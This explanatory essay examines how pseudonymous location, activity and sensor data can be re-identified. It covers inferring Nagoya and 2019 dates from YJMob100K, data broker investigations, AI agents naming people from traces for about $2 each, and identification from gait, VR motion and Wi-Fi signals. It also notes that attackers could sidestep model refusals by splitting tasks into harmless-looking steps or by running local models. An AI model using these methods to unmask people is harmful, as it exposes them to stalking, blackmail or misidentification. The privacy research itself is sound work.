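In *YJMob100K*, Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues (2024) published the movements of 100,000 people over 75 days, recorded by Yahoo Japan's phone apps, so that researchers could compare models that predict where people go next. To protect people's privacy, they divided an area of 100 by 100 kilometres into cells 500 metres wide, rounded times to half an hour, and withheld the city's name, the coordinates and the dates. Each row contains only a user number, a day from 0 to 74, a half-hour slot and the cell's position in the grid.

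Hiding the city and dates has no effect on unicity, because renaming every cell and day leaves the same number of matching traces. It does make an attacker's knowledge harder to use. Someone who saw the target at a concert on 12 November can't look that up without knowing which renamed cell and day correspond to the concert. This protection lasts only until someone works out which real places and dates the new names stand for.

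Pintér (2024), in *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, first worked out what real area the dataset's grid covered. The dataset's paper included a picture of activity across the grid, with visible roads. Pintér guessed that some of the quiet areas were water and recognised the two bays near Nagoya. An image-matching program then placed the grid on a real map. The program still found the right place after Pintér merged the cells into squares four kilometres wide.

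In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) identified the city by comparing the density of the traces with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, so nobody had to recognise a coastline. The publishers might have flipped or rotated the grid, so the researchers tried eight orientations. For each, they divided the area into 25 blocks and checked whether the busiest blocks in the dataset were also the most populated on the map. Nagoya matched best by a clear margin, with a correlation close to 1, and still did after they added random noise to every position.

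Yabe and colleagues had published a similar comparison as evidence of the dataset's quality. They estimated where users lived and found a correlation of 0.967 with the census populations of cities and towns. A dataset that represents a city this well will resemble the city's population map, so it is hard to see how the publishers could have kept the data representative while removing that resemblance.

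Mishra and colleagues inferred the dates from people's routines. They took the ten cells with the most users in residential areas and sorted the 75 days into two types by how activity rose and fell. Activity peaked sharply in the morning and evening on working days, as people commuted, and changed more gently on days off. The pattern of five working days and two days off showed that day 0 was a Sunday.

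Five other days off fell on weekdays. Four were Mondays, a common day for public holidays in Japan, but day 37 was a Tuesday. Mishra and colleagues searched the Japanese holiday calendar from 2015 to 2024 for a period with holidays on exactly these days and found only one, starting on 15 September 2019. The Tuesday was 22 October, the holiday for the new emperor's enthronement ceremony.

Day 27 then falls on 12 October 2019, when Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan. Activity in the residential cells was lowest that day. Yabe and colleagues had advised users to leave out day 27 because of a natural disaster, which they left unnamed to protect the location. Visitor numbers at a Nagoya exhibition centre also peaked during six events listed in public calendars, and the highest peak matched a motor show with about 205,900 visitors. Because the holidays, the storm and the events all fit, there is little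 reason to doubt the date.

The claimed "meter-level precision" refers to where the grid sits on the map. Users' positions are still squares 500 metres wide, and in a city one square can contain hundreds of homes. The evidence for the grid's precision is that small shifts no longer improved its match with the population map, but this doesn't measure how far off the grid might be. According to Pintér, the earlier reconstruction could be off by up to 500 metres in each direction.

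Mishra and colleagues also named nobody. Their subtitle refers to re-identifying 100,000 trajectories, but they deliberately stopped before linking any trace to a person. Their institution's ethical and legal committee approved the work, and they told the dataset's publishers and Japan's data protection authority what they had found.

### How exposed the people in YJMob100K are

Once an attacker has the map and the calendar, unicity becomes a practical matter. Mishra and colleagues measured it for several kinds of knowledge.

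| What the attacker knows | Share of people singled out |
|---|---|
| One random point | about 13% |
| Two random points | about 97% |
| Two places, with only approximate times | about 75 to 90% |
| Three places, with only approximate times | more than 94% |
| Home and work cells | about 68% |
| Home, work and one other regular place | about 91% |
| Home, work and two other regular places | about 98% |

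It makes sense that the 97% for two points is higher than the 69% that Farzanehfar and colleagues measured, since YJMob100K has a tenth as many people, cells of a quarter of a square kilometre, and time slots half as long. The rows with approximate times are more realistic, because a witness is more likely to remember "around lunchtime" than an exact half-hour.

For the home and work rows, Mishra and colleagues took each user's most frequent cell between 22:00 and 06:00 as home, and the most frequent between 09:00 and 17:00 as work. This rule will misplace night workers, and it may assign the same cell to both home and work for people who stay at home during the day. An attacker who knows the target's real workplace would then look for the wrong pair. The rule should work well for most people with ordinary jobs.

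About 2,000 users could be singled out by one location, because they had been in a cell that no other user in the dataset visited. Anyone who knows of such a visit can find the user's trace without knowing when it took place. About 11,000 users had been in cells with ten or fewer visitors.

Mishra and colleagues also looked at sensitive places, such as hospitals, places of worship, nightclubs and political offices. Among people who had been in cells containing such places, the most visited one alone singled out well under 1%. The two most visited singled out about 9%, and the three most visited more than half.

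These figures reveal less about private lives than they appear to. A cell counted as sensitive if it overlapped a place whose description contained a listed word, such as "pharmacy", "temple" or "shrine", and these places are common in Japanese cities. Someone whose phone appeared in such a cell may have been in the office next door. The top three cells help an attacker find a trace, but they don't show that the person was ill or religious. Repeated visits at typical appointment times would be stronger evidence.

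### Is being unique the same as being identified?

Privacy researchers have argued about how many points are needed since 2015, when *Unique in the shopping mall* (De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues) measured unicity in credit card records. Four purchases, each known by shop and day, singled out 90% of 1.1 million customers. News reports presented this as proof that anyone could be identified.

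In *A new privacy debate*, a set of letters to *Science*, Barth-Jones, El Emam and colleagues (2015) objected that the study had not linked any record to a name. They also objected that it assumed an attacker could obtain the four points but did not show how reliably anyone could do so. They added that the customers were only part of a country's population, so someone unique among them might not be unique in the country.

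*How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2015) points out that even someone who is unique in the whole population remains unnamed until an attacker finds another source with both the name and the matching details. This applies to every percentage in this section. Golle and Partridge had made the same point about their own results, but they chose to assume that if a unique link exists, someone will find it, because a publisher can't know what other data an attacker has. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to release a file, but it doesn't estimate how many people an attacker would identify. According to *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), attaching names to records used to require sophisticated technical knowledge.

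De Montjoye and Pentland replied in *A new privacy debate* that many people and companies already have the points needed to identify someone. A shop has its loyalty-card records, an app developer has its users' locations, and an acquaintance may have seen a receipt or a public check-in. They also rejected the idea that an attack counts only if it identifies every customer, since it matters very little to someone with a stalker how many other people the stalker could find.

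Wang and colleagues tested the objection in practice. They had the Shanghai phone records and the locations that the Weibo social network's app had sent to its servers for 56,683 of the same people. The phone company knew which records belonged together, so the researchers could check every answer. They ran seven published matching methods, giving full marks when a method ranked the right trace first and fewer when it ranked that trace slightly lower. The best method scored only about 20%, although five points singled out more than 75% of people in the phone records.

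Much of the gap arises because researchers calculate unicity with known points drawn from the dataset itself, so the points always match exactly. In Shanghai, more than 37% of the Weibo positions were over two kilometres from where the phone records placed the same person, and only 30% fell in the same time slot as the corresponding phone record. Weibo also had only four records per person on average. Everyone in the Weibo data was also in the phone records, which made the attacker's task easier.

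So unicity overstates what an attacker can do with sparse, inaccurate data from another system. Methods that tolerate such errors narrow the gap between unicity and the attacker's actual success, and Wang and colleagues' methods improved on the best earlier one by more than 17%. The gap should also be smaller for GPS traces, since phone records give the antenna's position rather than the phone's. Someone who remembers meeting the target at a certain café also has a more accurate point than most of those from Weibo.

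The objection that samples exaggerate how many people are unique is harder to dismiss. Writing for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, El Emam simulated a population of 22 million in which almost everyone had one double with the same purchases. In a 5% sample, a person's double is missing 95% of the time, so nearly everyone looks unique. El Emam concluded that 90% unicity in the sample could mean less than 1% in the population.

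Farzanehfar and colleagues tested El Emam's method on data where they knew the answer. Two points singled out 86% of a sample of 200,000 people. From that sample, the method predicts 30% for the full million, but the measured figure was about 70%. They also proved that the method always produces the lowest value mathematically possible. That value assumes that people who aren't unique come in identical pairs, which real people don't, so the extrapolation to 1% looks wrong.

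Someone who is unique in YJMob100K may not be unique in the area's population, because the dataset covers only a small share of it. Pintér estimates that share at about 1%. Suppose a person has the same home and work areas as 20 others, as was typical for US census tracts. In a 1% sample, the chance that none of the 20 is included, making the person look unique, is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Yabe and colleagues put the coverage at about 5%, which would lower the chance to 36%. Some of the 68% singled out by home and work are therefore unique only because the others who share their routine aren't in the dataset. More points reduce this problem, because they also rule out people outside the sample. The results for 60 million people suggest that four or five points are enough to single out most people.

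The protection a sample gives also depends on whether the attacker knows that the target is in it. If ten residents fit the known points and one of them appears in the file, an attacker who knows nothing else has a one in ten chance of having found the right person. An attacker who knows that the target took part can be certain, because only one trace in the file fits. De Montjoye and Pentland made this argument about bank customers. It applies more strongly to the example study, where volunteers are likely to tell a partner, flatmate or colleague that they have joined, and these are also the people most likely to know two or three places where the volunteer has been.

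## How does a unique trace become a name, and what have AI agents changed?

A colleague who remembers where a volunteer has been already knows whose trace to look for, but someone who buys or steals a whole file usually starts with the traces and wants the names. For many people, public records and websites supply the name because they connect it with a home or workplace.

### The steps from a trace to a name

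Suppose an attacker has the main file of the example study but not the key table, and wants to know who K7Q2 is. The attacker first looks for K7Q2's home and work anchors, the places where the phone spends most nights and most weekdays. The app records 96 positions between 22:00 and 06:00 every night, or 8,640 over the 90 days, so a few bad GPS readings have little effect on the home anchor.

The attacker can then use an ordinary map service to convert the home's coordinates into a street address. An error of 20 metres may point to the neighbours' house instead. They next search phone books, public registers and websites for people at that address. A detached house may lead to one family, and a large block of flats to dozens of names or none.

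Finally, the attacker checks a second source. If a couple lives in the house and one of them appears on the staff page of the company where K7Q2 spends the working day, K7Q2 is probably that person. Without this check, the attacker may identify the partner instead, or a previous tenant still listed in the phone book.

### Why the attack mostly failed in 2007

Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, tried all of these steps except the confirmation on 172 drivers. The drivers were Microsoft employees and their adult relatives, who had kept a GPS receiver in the car for at least two weeks. The most accurate way to find a home was to take the driver's last stop before 3 a.m. each day. Half of these estimates were within 61 metres of the true home. A program then looked up each estimated home in a free online phone book and took the nearest entry. At best, it named nine of the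 172 correctly, or about 5%.

The phone book greatly limited how many drivers could be named. When Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, only 33% were listed in it under their own names. It had no entry for 43% of the addresses and gave someone else's name for 11%. The remaining 13% were in buildings with several homes. So even an attacker who found every home exactly would have named only about 57 drivers.

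The maps were also poor, and software that converts coordinates into addresses often estimated house numbers by spacing them evenly along a street. It placed the drivers at their home addresses only 1.2% of the time, far less than people spend at home. Some drivers may also have parked away from home, or in garages where GPS doesn't work. An attacker might have had no way to tell the nine correct names from the wrong ones.

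Krumm also tested deliberate protections, counting correct addresses instead of names. Without protection, the attack found 22 of the 172 addresses. Deleting the positions around each home reduced this to zero only when the deleted circle had a radius of two kilometres, and rounding positions to a grid did so only when the grid points were five kilometres apart. A grid that coarse would hide most trips within a city. Much of the drivers' privacy came from inaccurate maps and an incomplete phone book, both of which Krumm expected to improve.

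### The names in data brokers' files

Krumm's program checked only one directory. Journalists with files from data brokers have since examined traces one at a time, using any public information they could find.

In *Twelve Million Phones, One Dataset, Zero Privacy*, Thompson and Warzel (2019) analyzed a file that anonymous sources had given to *The New York Times*. It held more than 50 billion positions from over 12 million phones in several American cities in 2016 and 2017, but no names or email addresses. In most cases, a home and an office were enough to identify someone. One phone belonged to a Microsoft engineer who visited Amazon's main campus one Tuesday afternoon and started a job there the following month. The reporters identified him within minutes. Nearly half a million people attended the 2017 Women's March in Washington, but the reporters could still identify a senior Defense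 Department official by following his phone from the march to his home in Virginia.

In 2024, the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained 3.6 billion positions from Germany as a free sample from an American data broker. They could identify several people whose home addresses were in the phone book and who named their employers on social media. One held a senior security role at a federal ministry, and another worked for an intelligence service.

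For *Targeting the EU* (2025), the same two newsrooms and partners in Belgium, France and the Netherlands analysed 278 million positions from Belgium, again from free samples. Each position carried a mobile advertising identifier, a code that Google or Apple assigns to a phone. This code links the phone's positions to one another, as a volunteer's code does in the example study. The reporters found 264 devices in the European Commission's headquarters and 756 in the European Parliament. They traced five current or former EU staff, three of them senior, to their private addresses, and two of the five confirmed that the data was correct. People who lived in detached houses with names on the doorbell were especially easy to identify.

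A short sample of location data can be enough to show where a particular person has been. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) describes how a reporter at the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo* found out where a colleague had been from data that a broker had provided for free. The data covered about one million devices over only two weeks in 2025.

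According to heise online's *Advertising tracking*, at least two German state criminal police offices have bought data from brokers, although there is no clear legal basis for using it. In the United States, KFF Health News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had told one company to stop selling data about visits to hospitals, dialysis clinics and abortion clinics. Little prevents other companies from selling such data.

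These investigations show that people with ordinary research skills can name the owners of some phones. We can't tell from them how often this works, because the reporters mostly looked for people in important jobs. Some phones also leave too little data to identify their owners. When a digital rights activist gave the reporters in Brussels her advertising identifier, they found only one position for her. Brokers sometimes add fake identifiers to make a file look larger. The work was also slow, and Thompson and Warzel spent months on their file.

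### Giving the search to AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can search the web, read what it finds and choose its next step without human help. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) measured how often a system of such agents could find a person's name from a trace.

Forty-three people in Switzerland gave their home and work addresses and consented to let AI agents try to identify them. The researchers generated three weeks of artificial positions around those addresses to avoid exposing anyone's real movements. They added GPS errors, gaps and invented leisure stops, and modelled the data on a real data broker's file. The agents received only the trace. They could use public information on the web, but could not contact anyone or create fake profiles.

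The system followed the four steps above and checked the evidence after each one. After finding an address, it used a Swiss federal register to look up how many homes the building contained. The search for a name could continue if the building was a single-family house, but could end if it was a large apartment block. A candidate's name then needed support from other sources, such as an employer's website that matched the workplace in the trace.

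The researchers, who knew the right answers, also searched the web by hand to see what the agents could have found. They judged that public information was enough to identify 25 of the 43 people, only the household for two more, and neither person nor household for the other 16. The table compares these judgements with what the agents did.

| What public information allowed | Agents named a person | Agents named a household | Agents gave no name | Total |
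|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the person | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Identifying only the household | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 19 | 5 | 19 | 43 |

The agents named 19 people and got 18 right. Those 18 are 72% of the 25 people who could be identified from public information, and 42% of all 43. An attempt cost $2.24 in model fees and took 17 minutes on average. With four attempts running at a time, all 43 finished within a day.

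The accuracy of the names may matter more than their number, because an attacker who gets 18 correct names out of 19 can act on them without checking each one.

### Who escaped, and how far the result applies

People were harder to name if they had little online presence, and easier if they appeared in a public residential register, as 19 of the 43 did. Living in a building with several households also made people harder to name, because the address matched several people. But in two cases where the agents named only a household, it was the right one, so an attacker would have learned at least the person's surname. In two others, the agents found the right name but rejected it, either because they couldn't confirm the workplace or because the building contained several homes. An attacker more willing to risk mistakes could have kept both names.

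People with a small online presence can still be misidentified. Public information couldn't identify one person, and the agents matched the address to the wrong name. They got another person's house number wrong and named the wrong household. If someone acted on such a result, a stranger could be held responsible for another person's movements.

The test covered only 43 people. Even if they had been a random sample, a result of 42% would be compatible with a true rate between about 28% and 57%. But they were volunteers who were easy to recruit, and 33 of them appeared by name on a company website. The agents also relied on Swiss registers, and some countries have no equivalent. The agents tried each case only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if they tried again.

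The artificial traces could have made the task easier or harder. Every home and workplace was a clear cluster, while real GPS readings may be too noisy to pick out the right house. But the leisure stops were invented, so they contained no clues, whereas a real trace might include a weekly evening at a sports club that publishes its members' names.

Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, but Krumm's figure is a share of all drivers, and the matching figure for the agents is 42%. Among people who could be identified from public sources, the agents named 72%, while Krumm's program named nine of about 57 drivers, or 16%. Both comparisons show a large improvement, but it's unclear how much is due to the agents. Maps are better than in 2007, far more people have a web page with their name and employer, and information from the Swiss building register contributed to the result.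 Thees and colleagues didn't test a simpler program or a human analyst on the same traces.

### What it would cost to name 5,000 volunteers

If someone stole the main file of the example study and ran the same system on every trace, the model fees would be:

5,000 × $2.24 = $11,200

The computing time would total about 1,400 hours. The thief would finish in 15 days by processing four traces at a time, or in about 14 hours by processing 100 at a time. At the Swiss success rate, the thief would get about 2,100 correct names and just over 100 wrong ones. Each correct name would cost a little over five dollars.

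The true number could be much lower. If most volunteers were students in large apartment blocks, the thief would often have an address shared by dozens of people, and there might be no staff page to identify the right one. The agents would also have less to search in a country without public registers of residents or buildings.

On the other hand, the study's traces cover 90 days instead of three weeks, and they record visits to the volunteers' real gyms, clubs and friends' homes. If the thief knows that the study recruited at one university, a candidate who appears on that university's website is more likely to be the right person. In the worst case, the university has published a photo of the volunteers at a launch event.

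A thief wouldn't have to pay to run the system on every trace either, because it costs almost nothing to pick out the traces that end at a detached house each night or include a visit to a particular clinic. Brokers' files can be filtered the same way. Running the system on the 264 devices that reporters found in the Commission's headquarters would cost about $590, although many of those devices may have left too few positions for the system to find a home.

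### New clues from text and photographs

The Swiss test relied mainly on addresses, registers and staff pages. AI also makes it easier to use what people write under pseudonyms and the photos they post.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could find the pseudonymous account of a known person. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles that their owners had linked to from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. One model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, a search found the most similar accounts, and other models chose the most likely match or declined to answer.

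Lermen and colleagues set the system so that 90% of its answers were right. It then found the correct account for 68% of people when choosing among 1,000 accounts, and for 55% when choosing among 89,000. An older matching method, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, found almost none. In a separate test, an agent with web access used the posts of 338 Hacker News users to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of one to four dollars per attempt.

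These results probably overstate the danger for people who try to stay hidden. Everyone in the tests had publicly linked an account to their real name, so they may have written more freely about their jobs and lives than someone with a secret account would. People who wrote more were also easier to identify. In a test that matched film discussions on Reddit, the system found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of discussions, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

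Lermen and colleagues didn't use location data, but their method could give an attacker the details needed to search it. Suppose K7Q2 writes on a running forum, under a nickname, about a Sunday race and a physiotherapy appointment the following Thursday. A coworker who works out that the nickname is K7Q2's then has two places with approximate times. In the Nagoya dataset, two such points were enough to single out at least three-quarters of people.

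A photo can provide the same kind of clue if an attacker knows where and roughly when someone took it. Removing the file's GPS coordinates was once enough to hide the place from most people who didn't recognise it. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) warns that vision-language models, which process both images and text, can now often work out the place from what the photo shows. As part of the project behind the report, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 such models on four sets of images in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. The models did poorly on ordinary street views but reached 61% accuracy on images like those people post on social media.

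Newer models may be more accurate, and accuracy also depends on the choice of images. In a test at Georgia Tech, the best model located photos with 90% accuracy, compared with 96% for a team of some of the world's top human geolocators. Almost anyone can upload a stranger's holiday photos to a chatbot, including the many people who could not get such a team to examine them.

A photo whose location has been identified is still a limited clue, because people post pictures days after taking them or share pictures that someone else took. Identifying the right city helps little if all the volunteers in a study live there. The view from a living-room window could be much more useful, because it might lead directly to the home anchor.

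### Is re-identification still too much work?

For years, publishers of pseudonymous data could reasonably respond to studies of unicity that identifying someone in the file might be possible, but would take a skilled investigator hours, and that few people would spend that long on a stranger. Lermen and colleagues call this protection practical obscurity. Statisticians call data de facto anonymous when identifying the people in it would take unreasonable effort.

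The argument never held for someone targeted by a determined stalker or an interested intelligence service, since either would readily spend a few hours on one person. It was a much stronger reason to expect that nobody would name everyone in a file. Assuming an hour per trace at $50 an hour, human analysts would cost $250,000 for the 5,000 volunteers, and one analyst would need about two and a half years. The agents cost $11,200, which a small criminal group could afford if it wanted to blackmail people over clinic visits. Nobody has timed humans on the same traces, so the saving could be larger or smaller. The agents also need no supervision while they search.

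Cheaper attacks also affect the legal status of the data, since European law considers which means of identification someone is reasonably likely to use.

AI companies could make identifying people harder again by training their models to refuse the task or by watching for suspicious requests. Lermen and colleagues doubt that this would stop a careful attacker, because summarising a profile, searching and ranking candidates all look harmless on their own. Thees and colleagues add that attackers could run freely available models on their own computers, where no company can see the requests. Directory websites might be a better place to intervene. Many limit automated visits, but a test with 43 people was too small to show how much that would slow an attack on thousands.

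Traces that are no longer protected by the effort of identifying them may still be safe, because an attacker needs the file and a public source that contains the name. A name that isn't public when the data leaks may become public later. A volunteer who lives in a large block and has no website today may buy a house next year, or take a job with a public staff page. Anyone who has kept a copy of the traces can then try again for about two dollars.

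## Can motion and environmental sensors identify people without location data?

The attacks described so far all start from location data, so a cautious team might delete the coordinates and keep only the motion and environmental sensor readings. An attacker could then no longer look up where a person spends the night, but the remaining data may still let them recognise the same person in another recording, infer a trait such as sex or illness, or work out where the person was. A sensor that works well for one of these attacks may work badly for another.

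### Why a new code doesn't hide someone's walk

People's walking rhythm varies with the length of their legs, and they differ in weight, posture and how hard they put their feet down. An accelerometer records each step as a peak, and the height, shape and spacing of one person's peaks stay similar from step to step. Over a day, the readings also show when the person gets up, travels and sits down.

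To recognise someone, a program summarises short stretches of sensor readings as numbers, such as the average force and the time between steps. It learns which numbers are typical of each person and assigns a new recording to the closest match. The program doesn't use the pseudonymous identifier in the file, so replacing that identifier doesn't prevent recognition.

Humans can also recognise people from their movement. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1977 experiment with six participants, in which viewers saw only the movement of eight points attached to each participant's body. People recognised their friends 38% of the time. Strangers judged the participants' sex correctly 63% of the time, only a little better than guessing. A statistical method reached 79% in 2005.

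Inferring a trait is in one respect easier than recognising a person, because the attacker needs no earlier recording of the target. The attacker can take a model trained on how a disease affects other people's walking and apply it to the target's data. Traits also help identify people, since knowing someone's age and sex rules out most other candidates.

### How much activity trackers reveal

In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, Na, Yang and colleagues (2018) measured how much activity data adds to such personal details. They used two rounds of a US health survey, in which 14,451 people had worn an accelerometer on the right hip for a week. They totalled each person's activity in 20-minute blocks, trained a model on the data from Monday to Wednesday, and tested whether it could match the Thursday and Friday data to the right person.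 The personal details were age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth. The table gives the results for the 4,720 adults in the 2003–2004 round.

| What the model could use | Adults matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Activity only | 5.9% |
| Activity, age and sex | 32.0% |
| All six personal details, no activity | about 81% |
| All six details and activity in 20-minute blocks | 94.9% |
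| All six details and one activity total per day | 87.0% |

Most of the 95% result came from the personal details rather than the activity data. Activity data alone still matched about 280 adults, where guessing would have matched one. When several people shared the same six details, activity data also identified the right person in most cases. Among children, activity data alone matched 10.5%, and adding the six details raised this to 87.4%.

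A 20-minute total doesn't record individual steps, so the model must have relied on people's daily rhythm and overall activity instead of their gait. Raw accelerometer readings contain much more detail. *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 studies of wearable sensors, including heart and brain sensors. The studies typically identified 86 to 100% of people correctly, sometimes from a few seconds of data. In one study, ten seconds of data from a wristband were enough to identify all 30 participants.

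These groups were small. According to the preprint of the review, only four of the 72 studies had 100 participants or more, and the 13 studies of gait had 34 on average. The review included only studies that had shown people could be identified, so it can't show how often researchers tried and failed. Where studies reported participants' health, almost all were healthy, although illness can make someone easier to recognise. In one study of heart signals, the easiest person to identify was a man with a heart condition.

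### Recognising one player among 55,541

The largest test so far used virtual-reality headsets. A headset and two hand controllers record the position and angle of the player's head and hands at least 60 times a second. In shared virtual worlds, the system sends this data to a server and to other users so that the player's figure moves on their screens. A player who uses an invented name therefore still shares their movements.

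Nair and colleagues used 2.67 million recordings of *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music. They trained a model on about five minutes of movement from each of 55,541 players and tested it on other sessions, almost always from different days. It identified 94.33% of players from 100 seconds of movement, 73.20% from ten seconds and 48% from two.

Identifying one person among 55,541 takes about 15.8 bits of information (log₂ 55,541). Measurements related to height and arm length supplied about 12 bits, enough to tell roughly 4,000 people apart. The remaining bits had to come from how the players moved. Their movements became more consistent with practice, and players with at least 100 recordings were identifiable more than 99.5% of the time.

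The game made the task easier because everyone responded to the same kinds of blocks, and the model had each block's position. It could compare how two people made the same cut, which is impossible when one person is cooking and the other is climbing stairs. An attacker may not need movement data at all. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) identifies players of four commercial games from the amount of data their devices send over the network.

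### Recognising people from Wi-Fi signals

Wi-Fi signals can identify people who carry no sensor. Radio waves pass through bodies and bounce off them, so someone who walks between a router and a laptop changes the signal slightly on each of its many frequencies. Devices measure these changes to correct errors. Since Wi-Fi 5, many also send the router a compressed report of these measurements, which it uses to aim its signal. The reports are unencrypted, so anyone nearby can record them without the network's password.

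*BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) tested whether Wi-Fi beamforming feedback reports can identify people. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 197 participants walked back and forth past Wi-Fi antennas, and 161 of the recordings were usable. A model trained on most of each person's walks identified who was walking in the rest with 99.5% accuracy. It still worked when people carried a backpack or a crate, even though it was trained only on normal walking.

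The researchers also checked whether the model was recognising the room at a certain time instead of the person. They gave it recordings of the empty room made just before each participant entered. It named the participant who came before or after the recording in only 2.3% of cases, close to what guessing would achieve.

This check can't rule out the influence of clothing, because each participant made a single visit of up to an hour and wore the same shoes and clothes for the training and testing walks. The result shows that Wi-Fi can recognise someone minutes later, but Todt and colleagues leave long-term reliability open. After training at one antenna position, the model also scored below 5% at the other three. A café's router might recognise a regular customer, but a system in the café across the street would need its own training data for that person.

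Sensors can identify people even when they aren't walking. *ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 154 people in a small room, most of them made while the person kept still. The system identified the right person 85% of the time from 60 seconds of data, and its top five candidates included the right person 99% of the time.

The system's mistakes suggest that it had learned more than the differences between people's bodies. When it misidentified someone from six seconds of data, it picked a person with a neighbouring participant number 62% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. If the numbers follow the order of recording, the system may have picked up gradual changes in the room or the equipment. Bhatia and colleagues can't tell whether this is the reason, and they recommend tests across several sessions.

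They also tested the method on another dataset, with six people in three rooms. In rooms the system had trained on, it identified exactly which of the six were present about 95% of the time, with up to five people there at once. In a room it had not trained on, this fell to between 14 and 28%.

### What happens after a week or on another device

*MultiGait* (2026) is the most direct test of whether recognition works across recording sessions. It compares cameras, radar, Wi-Fi and other sensors on the same people. For every sensor except radar, at least one recognition system exceeded 99% accuracy within a single session, but existing systems did not yet work well across sessions. High accuracy within one session is therefore poor evidence that someone could recognise the same volunteer a month later.

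Models can still recognize people by their motion after more than a day. Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, used recordings of 183 people who took a class in virtual reality once a week for eight weeks. When the training data included part of every session, the model identified everyone. When it was trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two, its accuracy was 78% using both full test sessions, but only 49% using about five minutes of motion.

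Miller and colleagues also trained the model on one week at a time. Its score fell from 86% after one week to 74% after seven, on a scale where 50% is guessing. This decline was slow enough that leaked motion data could still help identify people months later. The model identified people better from several short recordings made in different weeks than from one long recording, probably because it could learn which habits last. Long-running studies collect repeated recordings of this kind.

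The *Beat Saber* model did better across days partly because its inputs included players' height and what they were responding to, while Miller's model used only the speed and acceleration of the head and hands. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time, and another that reached 78.5% across five games.

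Suppose the example study also recorded accelerometer data and gave each volunteer a new code every week. An attacker could try to link each volunteer's weekly records by gait. This would be easier because the volunteer would use the same phone, probably carried in the same pocket, and the recordings would be only a week apart. The attacker would have to distinguish between 5,000 volunteers, many more people than in Miller's class, but each record would contain a week of walking. Gait could therefore undo much of the protection of changing codes, even if the file had no coordinates.

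Part of a match might come from the phone rather than the person. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025) points out that Wi-Fi devices can have subtle hardware signatures. If everyone in a test uses their own device, a model may learn to recognize the device as well as its owner. The device signature still helps an attacker link pseudonymous codes that belong to the same person, but it stops helping when that person buys a new phone.

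### Larger crowds and missing names

In most of these tests, everyone the model had to identify was also in its training data, so the correct person was always among the possible answers. *Transformer-Based Person Identification via Wi-Fi CSI Amplitude and Phase Perturbations* (2025) is an extreme case, with six people standing in a room that never changed. A real attacker may have a recording of someone who isn't in the training data, and the model must then return no match.

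Bhatia and colleagues tested this by leaving 31 of their 154 participants out of training. When comparing a participant from the training data with one who had been left out, the system assigned higher confidence to the one from the training data only about three-quarters of the time (guessing would give half). Na and colleagues had more success. When a quarter of the people in the test data had no counterpart in the training data, their model was right for 90.5% of adults, including cases where it correctly declined to name a match. That model also used the six personal details, and Na and colleagues expect accuracy to fall substantially if fewer people appear in both datasets.

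Even a low error rate produces many false matches in a large file. Frizzo and colleagues cite a study that recognised people across three headset models with equal error rates between 1.38 and 7.78%. At an equal error rate of 1.38%, the system wrongly rejects 1.38% of genuine matches and wrongly accepts 1.38% of strangers. If someone searched the example study for one volunteer with a system this accurate, the expected number of strangers accepted would be:

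4,999 × 0.0138 ≈ 69

At 7.78%, the number would be 389. A stricter setting would accept fewer strangers but miss the volunteer more often. The attacker could also use age and sex to shorten the list, as Na's results suggest.

An average error rate is a poor guide to how well a system identifies any one person. In *SoK*, a review of Wi-Fi systems that check people's identity, Braga, Rocha and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for relying on average accuracy, which can hide a concentration of errors among a few users. Averages can also hide a privacy risk, because someone with an unusual walk may be easy to identify even when the system's average accuracy is mediocre.

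As with location traces, a match alone doesn't give the attacker a name. An attacker can use a home address to search registers and staff pages, but there is no public directory of how people walk, so the AI agents in the Swiss test would have had nothing to look up. The attacker needs a second recording that is already linked to a name.

Companies are the most likely to have activity data linked to names, which they could match against a file without names. Na and colleagues imagine an employer that collects activity data from named staff in a wellness programme, in return for cheaper health insurance. A healthcare provider then shares patient records that include activity data but have codes in place of names. By matching the two sets of activity data, the employer could learn which employee has which illness. Deleting coordinates therefore protects volunteers much better from a stranger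 who steals the file than from their employer or the maker of their watch.

### Working out a route without GPS

Motion sensors can also reveal where someone went. In a car, the gyroscope shows how sharply the driver turns, the magnetometer acts as a compass, and the accelerometer shows when the car stops and starts. Together, their readings trace the route's shape, for example two minutes north, a sharp left, then a minute west. A program can compare this shape with routes on a road map and rank the ones that fit.

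Suppose a city has 50,000 plausible routes, and each turn, with its angle and the time since the last one, fits one in five of those remaining. After eight turns, the expected number of wrong routes that still fit is:

50,000 ÷ 5⁸ ≈ 0.13

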